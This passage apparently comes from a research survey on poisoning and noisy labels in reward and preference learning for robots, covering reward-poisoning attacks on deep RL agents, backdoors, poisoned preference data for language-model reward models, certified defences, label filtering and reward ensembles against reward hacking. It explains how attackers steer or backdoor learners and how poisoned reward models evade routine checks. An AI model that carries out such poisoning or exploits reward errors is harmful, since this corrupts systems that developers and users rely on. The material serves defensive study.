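where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the best and second-best actions in state $s$, and $Q^*$ is the true expected return from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards. Below this threshold, the agent eventually learns the best policy even if the attacker knows everything about the algorithm. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

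The threshold is usually tiny. In one example, an agent walks along a chain of five states, receiving a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.9, the smallest gap between two actions is about 0.14, so the threshold is 0.0069. In continuous control it would be zero, because there is always another torque almost as good as the best one. An attacker could then always shift the agent's choice slightly, though a slight shift need not reduce the agent's return much.

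Above the threshold, an adaptive attacker, who watches the agent's estimates, can succeed much faster than one who follows a fixed rule. In the chain, the attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall at the far end. The best adaptive attack took about 13 steps with changes of up to 1. A fixed rule took about 9,400 steps with changes of up to 0.2, and larger changes helped fixed rules only a little. The adaptive attacker's advantage disappeared when the limit was 0.1. Fixed rules took exponentially longer as the chain grew, because an attacker using one had to wait for the agent to reach remote states by chance, while an adaptive attacker can lead it there.

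Zhang and colleagues tested one neural-network agent on balancing a pole on a cart. An adaptive attack ruined a trained agent much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did.

### Black-box attacks on simulated robots

In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) studied how much damage an attacker can do without knowing the algorithm or the physics. They attacked PPO, SAC, TD3 and its predecessor DDPG in the MuJoCo tasks HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and Swimmer.

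The attacker gives the agent a consistent false reward function that penalises some actions and leaves the rewards for the others unchanged. A good learner soon avoids the penalised actions, which leaves the attacker little to alter, so a small budget can be enough. One version of the attack steers the agent away from an arbitrary set of actions, and another steers it towards randomly chosen ones.

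The researchers compared both versions with changes of the same size made at random times. The table shows the results on Hopper, where each altered reward changed by 25. A good hopper earns about 3.5 points per step. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 3,502.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps altered | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
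| SAC, steered away | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, steered towards | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, steered away | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, steered towards | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Each score is the best true return the agent reached in any test during training, averaged over ten runs. A score of 23 therefore means the robot never learned to hop properly, even briefly. Steering towards random actions was less reliable, and some of its results varied widely between runs.

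The random changes in this comparison all have the same sign, unlike zero-mean noise. Altering 2% of rewards by 25 shifts the average reward by 0.5 per step, too little to make hopping a bad choice. On HalfCheetah, such a shift cannot change the best policy, yet random changes to 1% of rewards still cut TD3's score from 9,610 to 7,694. The errors probably disrupted learning, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

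When the attacker could corrupt up to 1% of steps, reversing the sign of the reward did about as much harm as changing it at random, although sign reversal looks more damaging. Other researchers had used sign reversal to test a defence. Xu and colleagues warn that testing against weak attacks can give a false sense of security.

Knowing the task makes an attack stronger. In a separate test on Swimmer with a different kind of budget, PPO earned an average reward of 30.1 per episode over training without an attack and 14.8 under the black-box attack. When the attacker used an expert policy to decide which actions to penalise, PPO earned −2.2. All of these attacks follow fixed rules, so an attacker who also tracked the learner might do more damage with the same budget.

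### Installing a chosen policy

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) describes an attack meant to make agents copy a target policy. The further an agent's action is from the target policy's, the more the attacker lowers the reward. The targets were random, mediocre or expert policies. Xu and Singh measured success by the average distance between the agent's actions and the target's during training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

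The main robot experiment attacked TD3 on HalfCheetah by changing the reward by up to 50 per step, about four times the reward a good policy gets per step. The agents' actions moved close to those of the target policy unless the total budget was too small. With the largest budget, they stayed close long after the attacker had used it up and the rewards were correct again. An agent that has learned to avoid an action rarely tries it, so it collects little evidence that the penalty is gone.

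The attack also worked on other robots, but less completely:

| Task and learner | Target policy | Distance without attack | Distance with attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Mediocre | 0.54 | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2D, SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2D, SAC | Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |
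| Walker2D, SAC | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

These attacks require large changes to the reward. The expert hopper earns about 3.6 points per step, so getting the agent to learn its policy took a total change larger than everything the robot could earn. On Walker2D, the attacker's changes totalled about twice what an expert earns, and the agent's actions still differed considerably from the target's. Xu and Singh did not compare the attack with random noise, though there is no reason to expect noise to push an agent towards one particular policy.

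Backdoor attacks are more selective, because the agent behaves normally until a trigger appears. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) tested two backdoor methods that poison rewards and had worked well with discrete actions. Both performed poorly against PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Reacher. The researchers had adapted the methods to continuous actions themselves, as baselines for their own attack, so a better adaptation might succeed.

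### Poisoned preference labels

When the reward comes from a learned model, an attacker can instead target the labels used to train it, either by flipping labels on existing pairs of clips or by adding new pairs. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested label flipping in four domains, including MuJoCo. The attacks' success varied widely between domains and environments, so a result for one robot does not reliably predict the result for another.

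A poisoned reward model may also pass routine tests. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added poisoned comparisons to the training data of reward models for language models, and the reward models remained about as accurate on clean comparisons. Fluri and colleagues' theorems show how a low average error can hide a large error on rare behaviour in this way. The experiment used text, but a robot's reward model could have the same weakness.

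*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses theoretically how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs to install a chosen policy. It covers both learned reward models and direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model.

### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proven limit on the damage that any attack within a given budget can do. The threshold for Q-learning is one example, but it applies only to finite tasks. For offline reinforcement learning, *COPA* (2022) introduced certificates that work only with discrete actions and deterministic environments. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) extended certification to continuous actions and random environments.

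Their method uses differential privacy, a technique that developers also use to protect personal data. The training algorithm adds random noise to its updates so that no small group of records can have much influence on the result. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, then

$$J(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\; e^{-\varepsilon}\big(J(\pi)-b\,\delta\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy trained on clean data and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy trained on poisoned data. The numbers ε and δ limit how much the result can depend on the records that the attacker may alter. Suppose returns range from 0 to 100, the clean policy earns 90 and δ is 0.001. If ε is 0.69, the poisoned policy earns at least 45 on average. If the attacker may alter more records and ε rises to 2.3, the floor drops to 9.

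The guarantee covers every dataset that an attacker can produce by adding, deleting or altering up to a fixed number of records. It therefore holds even if the attacker knows the defence, provided the attacker cannot predict the random noise. The floor is estimated from test episodes, so there is a small chance that it is wrong.

In the Atari game Freeway, the method guaranteed at least half of the normal performance with up to 7.17% of the recorded episodes poisoned, compared with 2.05% in Breakout. Liu, Cullen and colleagues also certified returns on HalfCheetah, using a dataset of 2 million steps, but the Atari percentages may not carry over to it. Even without an attack, the noise used for protection lowered the average HalfCheetah return from 96.5 to 90.5 at the weakest setting and to 83.4 at the strongest.

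Two features make this certificate hard to use with a learned reward. To calculate the floor, the researchers trained 50 agents on clean data and scored them on the true reward, and someone who has only a learned reward model can do neither with confidence. The certificate also measures corruption by the number of altered records, but one flipped preference label changes the reward model, which may then change the reward of all 2 million steps. A useful guarantee would also have to cover the training of the reward model.

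### How realistic is the access?

The MuJoCo attacks arguably give the attacker too much access. The attacker reads every state and action and edits rewards during training. In a simulator, the designers' code computes the reward, and anyone who can change the reward could probably replace the finished policy instead. The changes are also easy to spot. A check that rejects implausible values would catch a change of 25 to a reward that is normally about 4, but neither MuJoCo study tested such a check.

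Reward attacks are usually defended as realistic on the grounds that people outside the project often supply the feedback. In *RLHFPoison*, a study of language models, Wang, Wu and colleagues identify a malicious annotator as the source of the attack. Wu and colleagues note that people often give feedback anonymously, and that preferences are subjective, so there is no correct answer to check them against. Attackers can also tamper with shared datasets. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack on the recorded rewards in such data.

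This reply shows that attackers can reach the training data, but not that they can alter it as freely as in the MuJoCo experiments. A labeller can only say which of two clips is better, and cannot subtract 25 points from the reward for a chosen action. Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels per task, so someone who controlled 1% of them could flip seven. The Hopper results show that altering 1% of rewards can ruin a learner, but not what flipping seven labels would do. Someone who publishes a dataset with recorded rewards has more power, because they can alter the rewards directly before anyone trains on them.

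## Experiments with mistaken preference labels

Most wrong labels are probably honest mistakes. People lose concentration, miss details, or have to choose between two clips that look the same. To study such mistakes, researchers reverse some correct labels, train a robot on the resulting labels, and measure how well it performs on the true reward.

### The pull of one wrong label

Wrong labels pull hardest on pairs that the reward model already ranks confidently, as the clips of walking and stumbling showed. Let $d$ be the predicted total of the better clip minus that of the worse one. The size of the training step is then proportional to:

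$$\text{correct: } \frac{1}{1+e^{d}} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{e^{d}}{1+e^{d}}$$

The ratio between the two is $e^d$, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) points out that it becomes enormous for large gaps.

| Predicted gap $d$ | Loss, correct label | Loss, wrong label | Pull of the wrong label relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
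| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 148 |

At a gap of 5, one mistake cancels 148 correct labels on similar pairs. If a fraction $p$ of the labels on a group of similar pairs is wrong, the pulls balance at

$$d = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The upper limit on the learned reward gap is 4.6 when 1% of the labels are wrong, 2.2 at 10% and 0.41 at 40%, so flipped labels shrink large gaps the most.

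A large network trained on few labels can fit a wrong label exactly by giving a falsely high reward to something that appears only in the wrongly preferred clip. This is more dangerous because the agent may later seek that thing out.

### Simulated teachers

Testing a defence on real people would take thousands of labels with known answers. Researchers usually replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the true reward of each clip and picks the higher total. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning, made this teacher less perfect in five ways:

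- A stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- A myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip.
- A mistake teacher reverses the correct answer at a fixed rate.
- A skipping teacher gives no answer when neither clip shows much worth judging.
- An equal teacher calls a tie when the totals are close.

Li and colleagues write that in 2021 an error rate of 10% was enough to make agents perform poorly. Later researchers designed defences against such errors and usually tested them with the mistake teacher, whose errors are called uniform.

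### How RIME filters labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) is the method that others most often use for comparison. It measures how surprising each label is to the current reward model, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label and the model's prediction. For a label that simply picks one clip, this is

$$D = -\ln P(\text{label})$$

which equals the loss in the table above. Training proceeds in rounds:

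1. Before any labels arrive, the agent explores and the reward model goes through a first stage of training without them.
2. The teacher labels a batch of pairs, and RIME computes $D$ for each label.
3. RIME keeps every label whose $D$ is below a threshold. The threshold starts high, because early predictions are unreliable, and becomes stricter over time.
4. If $D$ is very large, RIME reverses the label. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, put this limit at 6.9 in their version for fixed datasets, which means the model gave the label a probability below 1 in 1,000.
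5. RIME leaves the labels in between out of the update.
6. The reward model trains on the kept and reversed labels, the agent trains on the new rewards, and the next round begins.

In 2024, RIME performed well with uniform errors in up to 30% of labels. The method works if the reward model learns the correct pattern before the mistakes, which is likely when the mistakes are unrelated to what the clips show. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random, for example, about 80% of the labels are right for every kind of pair, so the model learns the correct order and its predictions differ from the wrong labels.

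But if all 200 mistakes fall among 250 comparisons of fast gaits, 80% of the labels in that group are wrong, and the model learns to rank those gaits in reverse. The 50 correct labels then have the largest $D$, so RIME may discard or reverse them.

For close pairs, there is also no threshold on $D$ that reliably separates correct labels from wrong ones. With a predicted gap of 0.1, $D$ is 0.64 for a correct label and 0.74 for a wrong one.

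### Errors that depend on the clips

Li and colleagues tested RIME on mistakes of this kind in 2026. For two clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the probability $N$ of a flipped label is a constant if errors are uniform. Their other models are:

- **Similarity.** The teacher confuses clips that are alike:

$$N = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1}{\lVert \tau_1-\tau_2\rVert^2}\right)$$

The distance is either between the clips' raw states and actions or between short codes computed for each clip by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data.

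- **Magnitude.** Large torques make a clip look unstable and confuse the teacher. If $\Delta$ is the difference in average torque size between the clips, then

$$N = \sigma\big(\beta \ln(1+|\Delta|)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \quad \beta = 1$$

The published formula uses a sine where the text describes the sign function. Even with the sign function, $N$ is 2/3 for $\Delta=1$ and 1/3 when the same clips swap places, although the paper assumes that their order doesn't matter.

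- **Margin.** The teacher is wrong on every pair that the current reward model finds close:

$$N = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\hat G(\tau_1)-\hat G(\tau_2)| < t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat G$ is the predicted total, and the choice of $t$ sets the overall error rate.

- **Hybrid.** Each pair gets a score $\alpha s_f + (1-\alpha)s_u$, where $s_f$ measures similarity or magnitude and $s_u$ measures the reward model's uncertainty. The errors fall on the pairs with the highest scores.

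An additional adversarial model places errors where RIME is least likely to detect them, which requires knowing the true answers.

The main tests used Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite, where an episode earns at most 1,000 points. The teacher gave 1,000 labels each for Walker and HalfCheetah, and 4,000 for Quadruped. The table shows RIME's final true return, averaged over five runs, with 10% and 30% of the labels wrong.

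| Errors | Walker 10% | Walker 30% | HalfCheetah 10% | HalfCheetah 30% | Quadruped 10% | Quadruped 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similarity, raw distance | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Similarity, compressed | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Margin | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
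| Raw distance + margin | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
| Compressed distance + margin | 829 | 267 | 569 | 433 | 523 | 150 |
| Magnitude + margin | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 898 | 550 | 565 | 408 | 508 | 85 |

Across error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, errors that depended on the clips did more harm than uniform errors in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 on Walker. The worst failures were on HalfCheetah at 40%, where RIME scored 309 with uniform errors, 2 with margin errors and almost exactly 0 with the mixture of raw distance and margin.

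Margin errors are so damaging because they train the reward model toward the wrong answer wherever it is unsure, and the mislabeled pairs change as the model changes. Magnitude errors were often easier to handle than uniform ones, perhaps because RIME can learn that labels on pairs with very different torques tend to be wrong. Results on three robot-arm tasks were similar. In a button-pressing task with 40% errors, RIME scored 1,238 with uniform errors, 2,907 with magnitude errors and 68 with margin errors.

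Many of the individual differences are uncertain. On Quadruped with 10% uniform errors, the standard deviation between runs was 270 points. All eight comparisons at a given error rate also share the same five uniform runs, so unusually good results in those runs would affect all eight. For the mixture of magnitude and margin errors, Li and colleagues tried several values of α and selected one separately for each robot and error rate, which probably exaggerates the mixture's harm.

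### Does filtering beat no filtering?

Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that do not check for mistaken labels. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before collecting labels and recalculates the rewards of stored experience whenever the reward model changes. RUNE trains several reward models and gives the agent a bonus for exploring where their predictions differ. SURF uses its reward model to label extra pairs, which can multiply existing labeling mistakes.

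| Setting | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 20% margin | 455 | 488 | 613 | 262 |
| HalfCheetah, 40% uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| HalfCheetah, 40% raw distance + margin | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |
| Walker, 30% uniform | 363 | 535 | 406 | 93 |
| Walker, 30% magnitude | 625 | 209 | 379 | 228 |
| Quadruped, 10% uniform | 575 | 268 | 247 | 201 |
| Quadruped, 10% raw distance + margin | 326 | 308 | 301 | 240 |

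They conclude that methods without filtering can do better than RIME in most settings, and report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in their tables are more favourable to RIME. With uniform errors included and adversarial errors left out, RIME has the highest average in 6 of 32 settings on HalfCheetah, 16 on Walker and 23 on Quadruped. So filtering clearly fell behind on HalfCheetah, but RIME led in most settings on Quadruped, although its pretrained reward model may account for part of that lead.

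A filter works better if it is designed for the mistakes the teacher makes. On Walker with similarity errors, Li and colleagues gave less weight to the most similar pairs and improved on RIME. This required knowing the type of error, and the most reliable version also required knowing the error rate. When they did not know the rate, they could use only the half of the labels least likely to be wrong, which still helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong.

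### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and can compare clips cheaply. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to provide preference labels on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on a task where a robot arm moves a football into a goal. For comparison, they also trained agents on labels with uniform errors at the same rate as the models' errors.

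| Task and model size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model was wrong on CartPole almost half the time, yet the agent learned far more from its labels than from labels with uniform errors. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, such as poles leaning by similar angles in opposite directions, so it still penalised large tilts correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that language models' mistakes resemble similarity errors.

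The other CartPole results support this less well, because the two larger models' labels led to lower returns than uniform errors did. Each of those results comes from a single run. In the football task, no agent succeeded with any set of labels, and one mistake was unrelated to similarity, because the model did not recognize that the ball was already in the goal.

### Reducing the influence of single comparisons

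Rajaram and colleagues changed how the reward uses labels instead of looking for wrong ones. Their method, SARA, splits the pairs, putting all preferred clips in one set and all rejected clips in another. One network encodes each clip as a vector, and a second combines random groups of clips from the same set into a single vector. Training makes the vectors of preferred groups similar to each other and different from those of rejected groups. The reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the robot's recent movement and for the whole preferred set. A mislabelled clip is then one member of a large group and has little in common with the others.

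SARA was tested on fixed datasets of robot movement with 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs, with up to 40% of the labels reversed. The table shows average scores over eight runs on two Hopper datasets. Preference Transformer learns a Bradley-Terry reward, while DPPO trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward.

| Labels reversed | Mixed data: Transformer | Mixed data: DPPO | Mixed data: SARA | Expert-heavy data: Transformer | Expert-heavy data: DPPO | Expert-heavy data: SARA |
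|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74 | 69 | 85 | 90 | 108 | 80 |
| 10% | 86 | 71 | 84 | 79 | 100 | 85 |
| 20% | 50 | 69 | 83 | 68 | 29 | 85 |
| 40% | 59 | 33 | 66 | 53 | 55 | 83 |

SARA's scores change less as label errors increase, but SARA can lose when labels are good. It beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 settings (six datasets at four error rates), by 5.5 points on average. When Rajaram and colleagues kept the contrastive training but compared individual clips rather than groups, scores fell in most settings, which supports their explanation.

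However, these datasets are a weak test of the reward. On one Walker2D dataset with 40% of labels reversed, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.14 with the true rewards, yet the resulting policy scored 94.

Partly to avoid this weakness, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used low-quality recordings from the DeepMind Control Suite in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. Their method first learns from unlabelled data which states tend to follow each state and action. This gives every state a code of 50 or 100 numbers, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. It then uses the labels only to fit the weights, so it has little capacity to memorise individual mistakes. A second stage also adjusts the codes, which improves performance but makes some memorisation possible again.

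With 2,000 labelled pairs, the full method averaged 847 on four Quadruped tasks, compared with 631 for the best older method. Its performance declined gradually as Yang and colleagues reversed more labels, but it was still ahead when 20% were reversed. It lost most of its advantage over DPPO near 50%, where labels carry almost no information.

### When people disagree

A label can contradict the majority without being a mistake. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a fast gait and 30% prefer one that saves energy. A single Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of the fast gait. The minority's labels then have a $D$ of 1.20, compared with 0.36 for the majority's, so a filter is more likely to remove them. Removing them widens the gap, which raises the $D$ of the remaining minority labels further.

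PrefMoE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, represents several standards for judging clips at once by combining four reward models, called experts. A routing network sets each expert's weight for a given clip, and the reward is the weighted average of the experts' outputs. An extra training term keeps the router from relying on one expert.

On six locomotion datasets labelled by 100 people, PrefMoE averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same network with one expert and 67.3 for a version of RIME. When Yuan and colleagues reversed more of the labels, PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points for every additional 10% reversed, the single expert 6.8 and RIME 2.5. With an extra 30% reversed, RIME overtook the single expert (59.8 to 57.0), while PrefMoE still scored about 74. RIME's filter was therefore the most stable against random mistakes. Its lower average is probably due in large part to its reward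 model, which rated each moment separately, whereas the others also used the preceding movement.

Another experiment varied the number of labellers from 10 to 100 and kept the number of pairs fixed. With 10 labellers, one expert did about as well as four. With more labellers, the single expert and RIME got worse, while PrefMoE hardly changed. This suggests that the experts capture real differences in taste, although a larger group may also include more careless people. Extra experts did not help where labellers mostly agreed. On a window-closing task, a simple reward model scored 75.4% and PrefMoE 73.8%.

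Averaging over experts still produces one policy for everybody. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead divide users into a few groups and train a reward model and a policy for each. The method assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their labels, retrains each model on its new group, and repeats. They tested it with 30 simulated users who gave different weights to qualities such as stable posture and low energy use. Three or five policies generally satisfied these users better than one shared policy or 30 separate ones. This largely held when B-Pref mistakes altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

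### Simulated and human mistakes

Real error rates are hard to measure. Rajaram and colleagues cite estimates of 5% to 38% and a 25% rate of disagreement between labellers, but these figures come from research on language models. We also can't tell from disagreement alone how many labels are wrong. Disagreement on about 25% of pairs could come from two people with identical tastes who each err 15% of the time, or from two careful people with different tastes.

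Human labels of robot behaviour can contradict the benchmark's reward far more often than most simulations assume. Yang and colleagues found that people's labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases on one dataset of a robot hand turning a pen, and in 55% on another. Random guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time, so the labellers may have judged something that the reward formula omits, although Yang and colleagues treat these cases as noise. The datasets are small, so chance may also explain part of the excess.

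Li and colleagues simulate plausible mistakes, but they did not compare them with human data and leave user studies to future work. Margin errors are probably harsher than human uncertainty, because a person who cannot tell two clips apart will guess and be right about half the time, whereas the margin model always mislabels such a pair. Showing the same person the same pair twice would help separate mistakes from differences in taste, because a changed answer cannot come from a difference between people.

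## Experiments with reward ensembles and conservative objectives

A reward ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately. Their predictions can differ even when they learn from the same labels, and researchers use these differences to judge where the learned reward is uncertain. A conservative objective lowers the value of uncertain outcomes or keeps the policy close to behaviour that the designers already trust.

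### Training and combining the models

Christiano and colleagues used three networks in most of their 2017 experiments. They trained each network on its own random sample of the labelled pairs, drawn with replacement, so each sample repeated some pairs and left out others. They then rescaled each network's output separately and averaged the results.

Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the reward's zero point, so one network may score every step lower than the others. Without rescaling, a rule that takes the lowest score would tend to use only that network's scores.

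*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a study of language models, compares the mean with two cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The standard deviation σ can replace the variance, and it has the same units as the reward. For $K$ models and a penalty weight $c$, the rules are then

$$\bar r = \frac1K\sum_k \hat r_k, \qquad \min_k \hat r_k, \qquad \bar r - c\,\sigma$$

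Suppose three models score two trajectories, a steady walk and a lunging run. All three give the walk a total of 3. Two give the run 2, and the third gives it 8, so the standard deviation for the run is 2.83.

| Rule | Steady walk | Lunging run | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 4 | Run |
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | Walk |
| Mean − 0.25σ | 3 | 3.29 | Run |
| Mean − σ | 3 | 1.17 | Walk |

If the run is really worth 2, using the mean has made the choice depend on one faulty model. But the third model may be the only one trained on labels for similar runs, and if the run is really worth 8, the robot loses 5 points by using the minimum.

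*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) gives more weight to ensemble members that are confident about a particular input. This would reduce the third model's influence if it had not been trained on lunges, but not if it were confidently wrong.

The result also depends on whether the minimum over models is taken at each step or over whole-trajectory scores. Taking it at each step amounts to worst-case training over a rectangular uncertainty set, which is too cautious when different models give the lowest score at different steps.

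### Errors that every member shares

Using the ensemble's minimum reward estimate prevents the policy from exploiting an overestimate unless every member makes it. If each of three models independently overrated 20% of bad behaviours, all three would overrate only 0.8% of them. An optimiser that tried 1,000 kinds of bad behaviour would still find about eight that all three overrated. With five models the expected number falls to 0.3, but this assumes the errors are independent.

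To see what happens otherwise, write each model's output as

$$\hat r_k = r + b + e_k$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_k$ is the error of model $k$ alone. The standard deviation between members depends only on the $e_k$. Adding members makes the average of the $e_k$ smaller but leaves $b$ unchanged.

For example, suppose the designer wants to limit strain on the motors, so a gentle gait is worth 3 and a violent one is worth 1. The labellers watch videos that do not show the torques, and they prefer the violent gait because it looks faster. All three models learn to score the violent gait 4 and the gentle gait 3. The violent gait's mean and minimum are both 4 and its standard deviation is 0, so every rule picks it, whatever the penalty weight. Adding more models trained on the same labels would not correct the mistake, because they would make it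 too.

The clearest evidence that ensemble members share errors comes from language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it, because all members had similar error patterns. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Robot reward models are often small networks without any such pretraining, so neither this method nor the size of its benefit carries over directly.

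The evidence on ensemble diversity in control tasks is mixed. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that different random starting weights were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions for choosing queries. But *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averaged 5 or 20 models that differed only in their starting weights and found no benefit. Both results can be true, since models may differ enough to show which pairs are uncertain and still share the errors that affect the policy. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) tests each member on the newest labels and resets those that do badly, to maintain diversity.

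Averaging can help when the errors are random. In a small task with finitely many states, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) trained new agents on reward models that earlier agents had helped to produce. With a single model, some new agents did much better than the earlier ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With an ensemble of five, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. The single models sometimes erroneously gave very high rewards to unfamiliar transitions, and the ensemble lowered these rewards.

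### Choosing queries

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among their reward networks to decide which pairs of clips to show people. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each network predict which clip people would prefer, and chose the pairs whose predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

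A pair of clips can be uncertain without being useful to label. The clips may show behaviour the robot will soon abandon, or be so alike that a person has to guess. Christiano and colleagues suggested choosing the queries whose answers are expected to improve the result most. Their experiments do not isolate the benefit of the ensemble, because when they replaced it with a single network, they also switched to random queries.

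### Seeking disagreement or avoiding it

An agent can also use disagreement while it acts. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RUNE, whose exploration bonus is a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \bar r + \beta_t\,\sigma$$

The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. Each of the three networks produces a reward between −1 and 1, so the bonus is at most about 0.06. It slightly favours behaviour that people have not yet judged, which the teacher can then label.

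Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. It raised the average success rate in 12 of 14 comparisons, and in the other two both methods reached 100%. With 500 labels, success at closing a window rose from 86% to 99%. With 10,000 labels, success at sweeping an object into a hole rose from 80% to 100%. But each average covers only five runs, and the 80% probably reflects four successes and one failure. Ensembles of three, five and seven models did about equally well.

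Mistaken labels make the benefit less certain. RUNE beat PEBBLE, the same method without the bonus, in only three of the seven settings tabulated earlier, where Li and colleagues corrupted the labels. A bonus for disagreement may lead the robot to states where the models disagree because of wrong labels, and more labels from the same error-prone teacher may not resolve the disagreement.

Recent methods still reward disagreement among ensemble members. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* adds a bonus for it that is always positive. *UBP2* (2026) trains ensembles of reward, dynamics and value models and plans optimistically where they are uncertain. For the reward, it separates uncertainty that more data could remove from random variation that would persist. Once the labels run out and the models become more certain, it switches from planning to a learned policy.

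Penalising uncertain reward reverses the sign of the bonus. In the earlier example, an agent that adds 0.5σ values the lunging run at 5.41 and tries it, while an agent that subtracts 0.5σ values it at 2.59 and walks instead. Trying the run makes sense while somebody can judge the result and a fall is harmless. The penalty is more suitable when no more labels will arrive or the robot could break something.

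A method can both seek uncertainty and penalize it if one policy collects the comparisons and another does the task. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) chooses simulated trajectories with high uncertainty as queries, but lowers the reward for uncertainty when it trains the final policy. Its guarantee requires well-calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the models' disagreement matches the size of their errors.

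Continuous control provides much less evidence for penalties than for bonuses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of rewards when value estimates or simulated annotators disagree. The disagreement between value estimates comes from an ensemble of critics, so the paper does not directly test reward ensembles. Its main result, a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking, comes from grid worlds. For Hopper and Walker2D, Singha claims only that the method maintained alignment.

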